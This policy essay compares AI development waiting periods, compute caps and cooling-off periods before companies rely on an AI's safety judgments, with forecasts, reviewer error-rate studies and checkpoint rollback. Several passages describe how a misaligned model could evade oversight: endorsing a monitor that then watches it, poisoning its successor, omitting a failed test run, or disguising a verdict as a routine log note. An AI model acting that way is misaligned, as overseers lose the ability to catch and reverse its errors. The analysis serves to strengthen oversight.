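A developer might try to avoid a wait by improving its models in small steps. Suppose a rule covers any model that is more than 5 points better than a reference model, and each new model gains 2 points. If the reference is always the previous model, the rule never applies, and the developer can gain 10 points over five models without waiting. Wang's reference is the last model to complete its wait, so the third model, which is 6 points above it, has to wait, as does every stronger model until the third one finishes. Anthropic's trigger applies to each small advance separately. If the company finished one every week, it could continue its research without a pause, always using a model that was two weeks old.

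A developer could also try to transfer a waiting model's abilities to another model through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. Wang's rule forbids this because producing those outputs uses the larger model, and the rule's permission to continue training applies only to a checkpoint's own weights. Anthropic's wording is less clear, because a company could say it was making an existing ability cheaper, not making future models more capable. The nine-month lag can cause a repeated wait. If a company distills a model that has already waited nine months, the small copy counts as new and must wait another nine, even if it can do nothing the old model could not. A capability cap would allow the copy without a second wait.

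Once a model is public, a developer could also get around the wait by having an outside company use the model to generate training data and sell it back to the developer. The AI Futures Project raises this problem for a different proposal, a limit on computing power for research, and suggests that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. A waiting period would need the same agreement.

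The remaining case is an emergency in which a model is doing harm and its developer has a newly repaired version that could stop it. Wang would let the auditor authorize one named checkpoint for early use against that incident, after which a standards body or the legislature would confirm or revoke the permission. These limits make it hard to use one emergency to justify general permission. Wang does not specify how soon the confirmation must come, and revoking the permission would not undo what the authorized model had already done. Anthropic needs no such exception because its waiting period does not apply to security work. It can therefore respond faster, but no outsider has to agree that there is an emergency.

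### Safety judgments made during the wait

There are good reasons for the safety-work exemption. A waiting period has little value unless people use it to find flaws, and the newest model may be the best at finding them. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Parekh notes that its models found many of them. Keeping a stronger model away from that work would leave some security flaws unfixed for longer.

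But safety work includes making safety judgments. According to *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, companies already use unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyze the results of safety tests. Suppose on day 3 of a 14-day wait, the new model concludes that a new monitoring method reliably catches sabotage, and on day 4 the company replaces its old method. This breaks no rule, because the wait starts when training ends and restricts only capability research. By the end of the wait, staff will have relied on the method for ten days, and it may be monitoring the same model that recommended it.

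The earlier condition adds the whole wait of w days to the reversal window. If the new model makes a judgment on day d of the wait, the wait adds only w − d days, and only when the commitment is using the new model for capability research. For any other commitment, the wait adds no time.

Suppose a flaw in the monitoring method takes 30 days to surface, and a decision can be reversed for 20 days after it takes effect. Under a 60-day wait, a judgment made on day 10 leaves 50 days before the new model can start capability research. Any decision to rely on the method for that research therefore stays reversible for 70 days, long enough for the flaw to surface. But the company can drop its old monitor on day 10, and that decision stays reversible for only 20 days, which is too short. Under Anthropic's 14-day wait, the research decision is also reversible for too short a time, because it has only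 4 + 20 = 24 days.

The rule does leave time to correct a mistaken judgment that the new model is safe enough for capability research. Nobody can act on that judgment until the wait ends, so a bad test result can still stop the plan. This protection is weaker if the new model helped to grade its own tests. A flaw that makes it behave badly might also make it misread the evidence, and a longer wait would not help if the company kept using the same model to grade the tests.

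The wait offers less protection against the new model's influence on its successor. If the model endorses a method for aligning future models, people and older models can use that method in the next training run immediately. The new model then helps shape its successor during its own waiting period, through work that counts as safety research. The nine-month lag is meant to postpone something close to this, an AI aligning the next one to itself. Apollo Research lists a similar hypothetical risk of internal deployment, in which a misaligned model tries to poison its successor. A model with bad aims would gain more from a role in alignment research than from most of the work that the wait forbids.

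A stricter definition of safety work would solve only part of this. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and says the rule should have no exemptions if they prove too complicated or too easy to exploit. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Their definition would make it harder for a company to pass off capability research as safety research, but it would not reveal a wrong verdict from a project purely about safety.

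Limiting what people can do based on a waiting model's conclusions would help more. When the model reports a bug, people can usually check the report, and a false alarm only wastes some of their time. If it reports that a system has no bugs, there may be nothing specific to check, and people may drop other safeguards as a result. A company could accept bug reports from the first day, with people or an older model reviewing any repairs. It would delay acting on each report that a system has no bugs, with a separate waiting period starting the day the model made that report.

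## How much time waiting periods buy

A 60-day wait does not delay the next model by 60 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model in the meantime. The delay depends on how much faster they would have worked with the new one. Two analyses from early December 2026 used the same simulation of AI progress, and both estimated a delay of a few months.

### How the simulation works

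The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating its own research to far surpassing people. It focuses on software, meaning better algorithms and training methods, which accounts for most of the progress in most runs. Researchers improve software by running experiments, which require code, computing power, and what the project calls research taste, or skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

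In the first stage, AI takes over the coding. The project extends the trend in METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, adjusting for changes in funding, staff and chips and for AI's own help with research. The stage ends when AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. Teams can then set up experiments much faster, but a shortage of chips to run them on limits the gain.

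In the second stage, AI develops research taste until it matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research without people. In the third stage, the intelligence explosion, AI improves itself. It becomes at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and later reaches superintelligence, which the project defines as being ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

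Two opposing effects determine whether AI progress keeps accelerating. Better AI is better at choosing experiments, so each experiment yields more. But researchers use up the easy ideas first, so each further gain takes more work. If the choice of experiments improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Otherwise, progress slows until the company gets more chips.

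A waiting period affects only the quality of the AI that does the coding and chooses the experiments. The company keeps its chips, its staff, its older models and everything it has already learned.

### Why the previous model is nearly good enough

Suppose a new model would make research s times as fast as the old model does. In a wait of w days, researchers using the old model get through work that would have taken w/s days with the new one. The wait therefore sets them back by

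delay per model = w × (1 − 1/s).

If the new model makes research 10% faster, a 60-day wait delays research by about 5 days, and if it makes research twice as fast, the delay is 30 days. The delay approaches the full 60 days only if the old model is almost useless by comparison.

Because chips also limit research, s is smaller than the improvement in the AI's own work. Karthik Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45, with labor including the work of AI. If a new model doubled the available labor and the company had no more chips, research would go about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). A 60-day wait would then delay research by 19 days.

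These delays add up over successive models. Häggström, who considers Anthropic's 14 days hopelessly inadequate, assumes for a rough count that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits would total 360 days at 60 days each, but only 114 at 19 days each.

The formula holds as long as each wait ends before the next model is ready. Late in a fast takeoff, the next model may be ready sooner than that. In an extreme example, each model doubles the speed of research, and the next three models would arrive on days 20, 30 and 35 without a waiting period. With a 60-day wait, they arrive on days 40, 70 and 90, because researchers are soon working with a model two or more generations old. The delay grows from 20 days for the first model to 55 days for the third.

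Without the wait, the gaps in this example keep halving, so every later model arrives before day 40. No real company could do that, but it is what running away means mathematically. With the wait, it can't happen, because nobody can use a model for research until it is 60 days old. This supports Amodei's comparison with a control rod, even if the wait does little to slow the earlier stages.

### The estimates side by side

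Gould and Bostock estimated the delay to superintelligence. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimated the delay to two earlier milestones, the full automation of AI research and the ability to automate nearly all white-collar work. The table also includes two measures that are not waiting periods.

| Measure | Estimate by | Milestone | Delay |
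|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
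| Six-week postponement of one training run | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | Dean and Larsen | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The two analyses of waiting periods differ mainly in the milestone they use to measure the delay. If the 3.5 months at the low end of Lifland's range refers to the 60-day wait, that wait delays AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 106 days and superintelligence by 126. The 14-day wait delays them by 28 and 37 days. The arithmetic above also implies that the delay should grow from one milestone to the next. But this agreement is not independent confirmation, because an error in the shared simulation would affect both analyses.

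Lifland assumed that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. He calls this generous because Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. His figures are medians of wide distributions, and a figure such as 126 days looks more precise than any forecast of this kind can be.

In Gould and Bostock's results, a wait about 4.3 times as long produces only 3.4 times the delay. One likely reason is that a longer wait slows progress, so a 60-day-old model is less far behind the newest one than it would otherwise be.

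Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. Lifland, however, calls even the 14-day delay non-negligible if Anthropic keeps to the rule throughout takeoff. He sees value in practicing the technique but wants a longer wait. His group believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development.

Anthropic has also pushed back its next model, according to The Straits Times. Lifland modeled this as a six-week postponement of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, while other research continues. He estimated that the postponement gains two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The gain is small because researchers keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so the later run produces a better model than the original one would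 have.

### Limiting computing power instead

Dean and Larsen point out that any rule that slows AI development must either reduce one of its inputs or make companies use their inputs less efficiently. A waiting period reduces the quality of AI labor. Their proposed compute cap would reduce the computing power available for capability research by limiting the share a company may use for it. This research includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that supports this work.

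The company could use the rest of its chips for customers and safety. In Dean and Larsen's example of an audited disclosure, capability research falls from 66% of computing power to 20% after the change. The share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for research that does not improve capabilities rises from 4% to 11%.

The formula Tadepalli uses helps explain why a cap might achieve more than a short wait. If capability research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 15%, that research keeps 23% of its chips. With labor unchanged, progress drops to about half its earlier speed. But AIs that do research also run on the capped chips. If all labor shrank in the same proportion, progress would drop to 23% of its earlier speed.

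Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They call the estimate rough and are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

Tadepalli offers another argument for restricting chips. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. Once he counts that added computing power, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half. If he is right, a company would lose less by giving up its newest model for a while and more by giving up chips. However, the split depends partly on how the added chips are counted, because on this account the company added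 them in response to AI making its researchers more productive.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (November 24, 2026), Lifland and Dean judge caps to be "similarly good or slightly better" than lags and freezes. They are responding to Evan Hubinger, who favors blocking internal deployment over reallocating computing power. They say their verdict could very possibly change, and that advocates should push for whichever rule is significantly more feasible. If politics were no obstacle, they think it would be best to combine a cap with a lag or freeze, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag or freeze has long-term and structural benefits.

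One version of the proposed lag would let a company use a newer model for research if that model is no more capable than the models the company had X months earlier. The company would then not have to wait a second time to use small distilled copies.

### How far the estimates depend on guesses

The AI Futures Project based some of the simulation's inputs on data and chose the rest by intuition, and the results vary widely. With Lifland's December 2025 inputs, AI went from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. After considering what the simulation leaves out, he raised these figures to 30% and 60%. Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the group, called the simulation the best available model of an intelligence explosion but trusted it less on how fast takeoff would be than on when it would begin.

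The December 2025 version does not model automation of chip design, chip production or the wider economy, and it does not treat data shortages separately. It also leaves out the possibility that companies with vast amounts of AI labor would switch to research that needs fewer experiments. If they did, labor could replace chips more easily, so a cap would slow progress less than the estimate implies, and a wait would slow it more.

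Ron Bodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026) presents a variant of the AI Futures Project's forecast that divides research taste into two skills. The first is judging whether a gain in a small experiment will carry over to a large one, and the second is judging whether a better score reflects anything of real value. Researchers can check the first fairly easily, but the second is much harder to check. If AI improves equally fast at both, the variant's date for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. If AI improves only a sixth as fast at the second skill, that single change delays the date by 20 months, to February 2029.

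That shift is larger than any delay in the table. The assumption probably affects the delays too. When new models are only slightly better at the judgment that limits the pace of research, a 60-day-old model is almost as useful as the latest one, so a wait slows the company very little.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which algorithms improve only through computing power spent on experiments. Halving the growth of computing power halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. AI labor has no separate effect in the model, so a waiting period would delay nothing. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out an explosion driven by software alone. METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic counts against the assumption, and even Tadepalli's lower figure leaves room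 for a wait to have some effect.

### Total delay and time to examine each model

The estimates so far measure total delay, or how much later a milestone arrives. Reversibility depends more on how long people have to examine each model between the end of its training and its first use in building a successor.

A 60-day wait guarantees 60 days to examine each model, whichever takeoff forecast is right. Over Häggström's six generations, that adds up to 360 days. If Gould and Bostock are right, the waits would delay superintelligence by only 126 days, because research continues during testing. This small delay is a weakness if the waits are meant to postpone superintelligence, but if they are meant to catch errors before anyone builds on them, it means little time is lost. The total delay also matters, however, because some errors may be undetectable until researchers invent better tests.

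A cap may delay takeoff by a year without guaranteeing any time to examine a new model, since the company can use the model to build its successor on the day training ends. But a cap does slow the accumulation of commitments that depend on research. Halving the speed of research roughly doubles the reversal window, whereas a wait adds a fixed number of days. In the earlier example of a 45-day lag and a 15-day window, halving the speed extends the window to 30 days, which is too short, and quartering it extends the window to 60, which is enough. If the original window is 2 days, quartering the speed extends it to only 8, while a 60-day wait extends it to 62.

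A cap can also shorten the detection lag if some of the chips go to testing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two ways to get more computing power for safety, taking it from capability research or taking it from customers. Both produce the same direct gain in safety. Taking it from capability research also delays each new capability, whereas taking it from customers does not change the timing. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but people also spend longer exposed to the risks at each capability level.

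Dean and Larsen's example gives most of the freed computing power to customers, whose growing dependence would make a flawed model harder to withdraw.

Postponing the pretraining run looks better by this measure. It delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days but gives staff six more weeks to find errors in the safety decisions the run depends on. If they discover in the fifth week that a method for filtering the training data is unsound, they can replace it before the run starts. If they discovered this after the start, they would have to repeat some of the training or accept the flaw. The benefit is limited to that run, though. A freeze sets no end date for examining models above its limit, but it guarantees no time for examining models below it.

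Examination time in days can also overstate how much work testers do. In the example with models arriving on days 40, 70 and 90, three models are waiting on day 95, and a single team has to divide its attention among them. When models arrive faster than their waits expire, the effort available for each one depends on the size of the team and the time between models. A cap lengthens that time, but a longer wait does so only if it slows research. A company with few testers may therefore need both a wait, so that slow-to-surface flaws have time to appear, and a cap, so that testers have time to look for them.

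## Cooling-off periods before relying on an AI's safety judgment

A cooling-off period is a fixed delay between an AI's safety judgment and the first action that relies on it. The delay applies whichever model made the judgment, including models that have already completed a waiting period for new models. Without it, if a model that completed its wait months ago concludes that a new monitoring method works, the company can switch to that method the same day.

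To apply a cooling-off period, a company has to decide when it starts and which actions count as relying on the AI's judgment. The most sensible start is the day the AI hands over its final conclusion together with the data, code and logs behind it, since reviewers can do little without those. An action counts as reliance if the company would not have taken it without the AI's judgment. For example, a company relies on that judgment if it retires an old monitor because an AI endorsed a new one, but not if it runs the new monitor alongside the old one.

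AI judgments in favor of more caution, such as bug reports, need no delay. But the delay should apply to AI-written reports that an employee signs. Otherwise a company could avoid every wait by having someone approve the AI's verdict and calling it a human decision.

### From a test result to a verdict on a successor

The right length for a cooling-off period depends on what the company would do based on the judgment. Staff often respond to a good test result by giving a model more access, which they can withdraw within days, but the result may hold only under the conditions of the test. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave an example in an interview with Reed (2026). Around 2022, his team at DeepMind had a model that was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it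 still answered questions acceptably but readily wrote racist poems. A judgment that the model was not racist would have held only for factual questions, and a few requests for poems would have shown this.

A training method is harder to undo, because it affects every model that a company trains with it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods against failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best method outperformed the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. People had chosen the benchmarks for judging the methods in advance, so others can repeat that part of the check. Establishing that a better score means a more honest model is harder. If it doesn't, the company may have to return to an older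 checkpoint and repeat the training.

The problem gets worse if agents also choose the benchmarks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that a flaw in an agent-proposed metric would spread to all later research that optimizes for that metric.

Their main concern is what they call the "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next generation of agents is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its own successor. A mistaken assessment at one step can therefore corrupt the evidence at the next.

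Bowkis and colleagues point out that the verdict can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. For example, an agent might write ten papers that each give some evidence that its successor is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how such agents behave. If that theory is wrong, it undermines the evidence in all ten.

Suppose, for illustration, that the successor is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper is certain to come out favorable if the successor is not scheming and has a 50% chance if it is. If the papers are independent, ten favorable results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and a wrong theory would make all ten papers favorable whether or not the successor is scheming, the chance of scheming is still about 9%. Reviewers who spent a cooling-off period rerunning the ten experiments would not detect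 an error in the theory. They would learn far more by testing the theory itself.

### Proposals that come close

Nobody appears to have proposed a cooling-off period for individual safety judgments made by an AI, but related proposals contain most of its parts. The closest is an online post titled *Proposal*, in which AI companies would publicly commit to pausing development of any agentic system that tries to persuade them to improve it further. During the pause, which would last perhaps four months, the company would cut the system off from the internet, stop training it and audit it for hidden misalignment, inventing better detection tools if necessary.

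As in a cooling-off period, an AI's conclusion triggers the delay, and the company must use the time for checking. But the post covers only an AI's argument for its own improvement, and the delay holds up the whole system instead of one decision. Its author hopes that an AI that knew about the commitment would avoid making the argument, because an audit would probably be bad for the AI's goals. With safety judgments in general, the same incentive could do harm, because an AI that wanted people to adopt its verdict quickly might present it as something else, such as a routine note in a test log.

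Irving favors a broader measure, in which governments try for pauses of at least a few months when companies are close to training a really dangerous model, so that the companies can move resources from capabilities to safety. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) calls for oversight requirements that increase as AI speeds up research, which is one way to keep a cooling-off period from becoming too short. To record when the period starts, a company could file the AI's judgment with an auditor, just as Wang would have it file the hash of a whole model.

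### What reviewers should do with the time

The company can give reviewers the question and the raw data, and have them write down their own conclusion before they read the AI's answer and compare the two. This helps because errors are hard to find just by reading a well-written report. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval makes AI research look correct to people, so the errors that remain are mostly the ones people miss.

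If the data are wrong, people who analyze them again will repeat the mistake. Reviewers therefore also need to replicate the work by running the experiments again, and for this they need the original code and logs. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of earlier work, describes a researcher who tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone and succeeded with 63.5%. When reviewers have only the text, a replication may fail because the result is wrong or because the description is inadequate, and they can't tell which from the failure alone.

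People or models from a different family should do the replication, because models that learned from similar data tend to make the same mistakes. According to the same review, a panel of nine AI judges made the same errors so often that it was worth only about two independent votes. Asking nine copies of one model to confirm that model's verdict may provide even less independent evidence.

Some flaws appear only in use, so the wait should include a limited trial. Staff can run a new monitor alongside the old one on the same agents, act only on the old one's alarms, and investigate every disagreement. They can try a new training method on a contained model that no one uses for other work. An AI's verdict on a successor is the hardest to test this way because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely give a sufficiently advanced AI the chance to do serious harm and then watch what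 it does. A trial can only use substitutes for that situation, and people still have to judge how much they can conclude from the results.

### How often reviewers catch errors

In the controlled trials that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* covers, human reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into a manuscript, and training helped little. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker on 2,500 published AI papers, 2,100 of them from two leading conferences. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. People examined 316 of the flags and found that 263 were genuine. Many of these mistakes may be harmless, since nearly a third were in the text and an error in a formula doesn't necessarily change a paper's conclusion.

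AI reviewers do better on planted errors, but results depend heavily on the system, so a rule that required only "a review by AI" would allow weak reviewers as well as strong ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the two best systems caught 61% and 71% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, and 77% and 81% in machine-learning papers. Two open-weight models tuned to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3%, even in that field.

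When Litvak pooled the findings of every system, they covered 93 of the 100 errors. This is consistent with the finding that a panel of nine was worth two votes, because a panel that votes can outvote the one member who noticed the flaw, whereas pooling counts an error as found if any system flags it. For a cooling-off period, pooling is the better choice, with people following up each flag. The drawback is false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

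The seven errors that no system caught were all cases where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This gap is worrying for safety judgments because an AI could reach a favorable verdict by leaving out a test run that went badly, and reviewers who read only its report would see nothing wrong.

Research done by AI seems to need these checks more than most. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an evaluation by Beel and colleagues in which five of twelve AI-run experiments failed to execute, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers. It also describes work by Luo and colleagues on hidden flaws in the methods of two AI research systems. Audits based on the manuscript alone were correct 53.7% of the time, on a balanced set of cases where guessing would have been correct about 50% of the time. With records of how the system did the work,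 accuracy rose to 81.5%. This improvement is the best argument for starting a cooling-off period only after the AI has provided its logs.

These figures probably overstate how well reviewers find errors. Experimenters plant errors they know how to describe, and sometimes remove the hardest ones. For a study of human reviewers in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers used AI to generate errors for an AI-written paper, then removed duplicates and errors that would be almost impossible to find in the time available, which left 36. The errors that AI systems make on their own can be much stranger. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

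The experiments mostly report the share of errors caught, so they offer little evidence on how long reviewers need. The best available guide is how long METR's real reviews have taken: three weeks of active evaluation for GPT-5 and at most sixteen weeks for Anthropic's August risk report. Both reviews, however, covered far more than a single judgment.

### How long to wait

A simple formula can show what the length should depend on. It is an illustration, and its inputs are invented. Suppose an AI's judgment is wrong with probability p, and reviewers find an existing error at a rate of λ per day, so that they need 1/λ days on average. If they don't find it before the company relies on the judgment, the company loses L. Each day of waiting costs c. After T days, the chance that an existing error is still hidden is e^(−λT), so the expected cost is

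cT + pL × e^(−λT).

An additional day costs c and reduces the expected loss by pλL × e^(−λT). Waiting remains worthwhile until the two are equal, which gives the best wait as

T* = ln(pλL/c)/λ

if pλL is greater than c. If it is not, even the first day costs more than it saves, and the best wait is zero.

This example assumes a 5% chance of error, reviewers who need 30 days on average, and a loss of 1 for each day of waiting. The best wait is about 15 days if an undetected error would cause a loss of 1,000, and about 84 days if the loss would be 10,000. The table covers other losses and review speeds.

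| Loss from an undetected error | Reviewers need 60 days on average | 30 days | 15 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 15 | 18 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 127 | 84 | 53 | 23 |
| 100,000 | 265 | 153 | 87 | 35 |

The top row might represent a test result and the bottom row a verdict on a successor. Waiting makes little difference for the test result. If reviewers need 30 days, the 15-day wait reduces the expected cost only from 50 to 45. At a loss of 10,000, the 84-day wait reduces it from 500 to 114. If nobody has found an error by then, the chance that the judgment is wrong has dropped from 5% to about 0.3%.

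Faster review usually shortens the best wait, but the top row shows an exception. When the loss is 1,000, the best wait is 18 days if reviewers need 15 days, but no wait is justified if they need 60. If nobody is reviewing the judgment, λ is zero and waiting has no benefit, however large the loss.

The number of judgments under review therefore matters. If a team that needs 30 days for one judgment divides its time equally between two, λ falls to 1/60 for each. With a loss of 1,000, neither is then worth delaying. The company would do better to act on one without delay and have the team spend all its time reviewing the other. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to produce so much research that reviewers will feel pressure to hurry, so companies will need to choose which judgments to delay.

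The formula also assumes that reviewers would find every error if they had enough time, but the evidence suggests they would not. If they can ever find only 30% of errors, p in the formula for T* becomes 0.3 × p, because waiting doesn't help them find the rest. At a loss of 10,000 and an average of 30 days, the best wait then falls from 84 days to 48, and the expected cost, including the wait, is about 428. If better logs and a second family of models raised the share to 80%, the best wait would be 78 days and the expected cost about 208. No wait could bring the expected cost that low with reviewers who can find only 30% of errors, because the errors they can never find account for 350.

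A company could estimate λ by experiment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which a red team has an agent hide errors in research papers and a blue team, with help from agents, tries to catch them. If the company recorded the day the blue team found each error, it could estimate λ and list the errors the team never found. The other inputs are harder to estimate, but a rough value of L may be enough. If errors take an average of 30 days to find, doubling L adds only 21 days to the wait, provided some wait was already worthwhile.

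### Evidence from guns, sales contracts and drugs

No AI company has used cooling-off periods long enough to show whether they work, so the evidence on mandatory timing rules comes from other fields. The most encouraging results concern handguns. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) examined every change between 1970 and 2014 to US states' waiting periods, which typically make a buyer wait two to seven days for a gun. The study compared changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with changes in other states, controlling for background checks, poverty, alcohol consumption and other factors. It estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 a year in an average state.

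States choose when to pass such laws, so their homicide rates might have fallen anyway. The researchers therefore also examined the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait from 1994 to 1998. Nineteen states had a wait only because of this law. The estimated drop in gun homicides was again 17%. Homicides without guns did not change significantly, which suggests that people did not simply switch weapons. Gun suicides also appeared to fall, but that result did not hold when the analysis allowed each state its own trend over time.

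Luca and colleagues think the laws work because anger and suicidal impulses pass. A buyer can calm down in five days without anyone's help, but an AI's mistaken judgment is just as wrong after two weeks. Human eagerness could fade in that time, for instance if managers want to adopt a new method because a launch is close. The study is good evidence that a short, binding delay can change what people do, but it gives no reason to expect a delay to reveal errors without review.

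Cooling-off periods have a less successful record in consumer law. US rules give buyers three days to cancel certain purchases, such as those from door-to-door sellers. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports a survey in which 200 of the 1,875 businesses called agreed to answer questions. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of the right to cancel, 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% of buyers did. Among sellers that gave only written notice, 53% said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those that also mentioned the right aloud.

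These figures come from sellers' own estimates, and only about a tenth of the businesses took part. Few cancellations also don't prove that the right is useless. Sovern told Marketplace (2024) that sellers might be offering better deals because customers can back out. Most customers may also have been content. But a 1981 survey that Sovern describes found a more basic problem, which was that most buyers had to decide whether to cancel before they could see what they had bought. None of the more than 1,400 consumers surveyed reported using the right, and 82% of the buyers received their goods only after the three days had passed. In the terms of AI safety decisions, the detection lag was longer than the reversal window. A two-week cooling-off period would have the same fault if the company lacked the computing power to rerun an experiment until the third week.

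Consumer rules also differ in that the customer signs a contract first and then has to act to undo it, whereas a company under an AI cooling-off rule may not rely on the judgment until the time is up. The customer's position is weaker, partly because people grow attached to what they already have. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* concludes from an online survey of 759 consumers that people offered a cooling-off period don't change their minds, even when they consider the alternative better. Harrison proposes that a contract should lapse unless the buyer confirms it between 24 and 48 hours after signing, with the seller unable to contact the buyer in the meantime. An AI company that adopted a new monitor immediately and reserved the right to switch back within 14 days would be copying the kind of withdrawal right that consumers rarely use.

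Drug reviews show what can happen when reviewers face a deadline. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed to deadlines in the 1990s in exchange for fees from drug companies, and by 2008 its target was to decide on 90% of applications within ten months. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared how often drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline and other drugs later had a severe safety problem, meaning that the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind. The paper first reported rates of 14% for drugs approved near the deadline and 3% for the others.

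The FDA then pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that the study had missed four or five warnings, but said that the agency's records had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* gives the corrected rates as 15% for 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% for 226 others. Those rates represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few missing warnings can change the comparison considerably.

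Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that decisions pile up just before deadlines. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, responded that the 2012 analysis contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and included those explanations, they found that the link between time limits and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but that does not make the criticism wrong. There is good evidence that deadlines affect when reviewers decide, but it is much less certain that they make the decisions worse.

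An FDA deadline limits how long a review may take, while a cooling-off period sets the minimum time before anyone may rely on a judgment. However, a cooling-off period becomes a deadline for reviewers if the company may go ahead as soon as it ends. Reviewers who found something odd on day 12 of a 14-day period would have two days to prove that it mattered. Harrison's idea of requiring confirmation could prevent this. When the period ended, the company could rely on the judgment only if a named person confirmed that the reviewers had finished and found no serious error. Otherwise, the judgment would lapse. Slow reviews would then delay the company, giving it a reason to employ enough reviewers but also giving managers a reason to press the named person to sign.

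## Keeping old checkpoints and being able to return to them

Some wrong judgments will get past the reviewers, however long the cooling-off period. The company then needs to roll back to an earlier checkpoint or way of working. It can return only to what it has kept, and staff have to decide what to keep long before anyone knows about the error.

### What a rollback needs

To run an old model again, a company needs its weights. To continue training it, the company also needs the state of the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights. The usual optimizers store two running averages for every weight and use them to calculate how far to move it next. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on saving checkpoints, calls this state essential for restarting training, and *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that leaving it out can make resumed training unstable.

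The optimizer state makes full checkpoints large. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives a size of 1,863 GiB for a model with 166.7 billion parameters (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte). The main weights account for only 621 GiB of that, and a compact copy sufficient to run the model would take about 310 GiB. A company that wants to save on storage therefore has a reason to keep only the compact copy.

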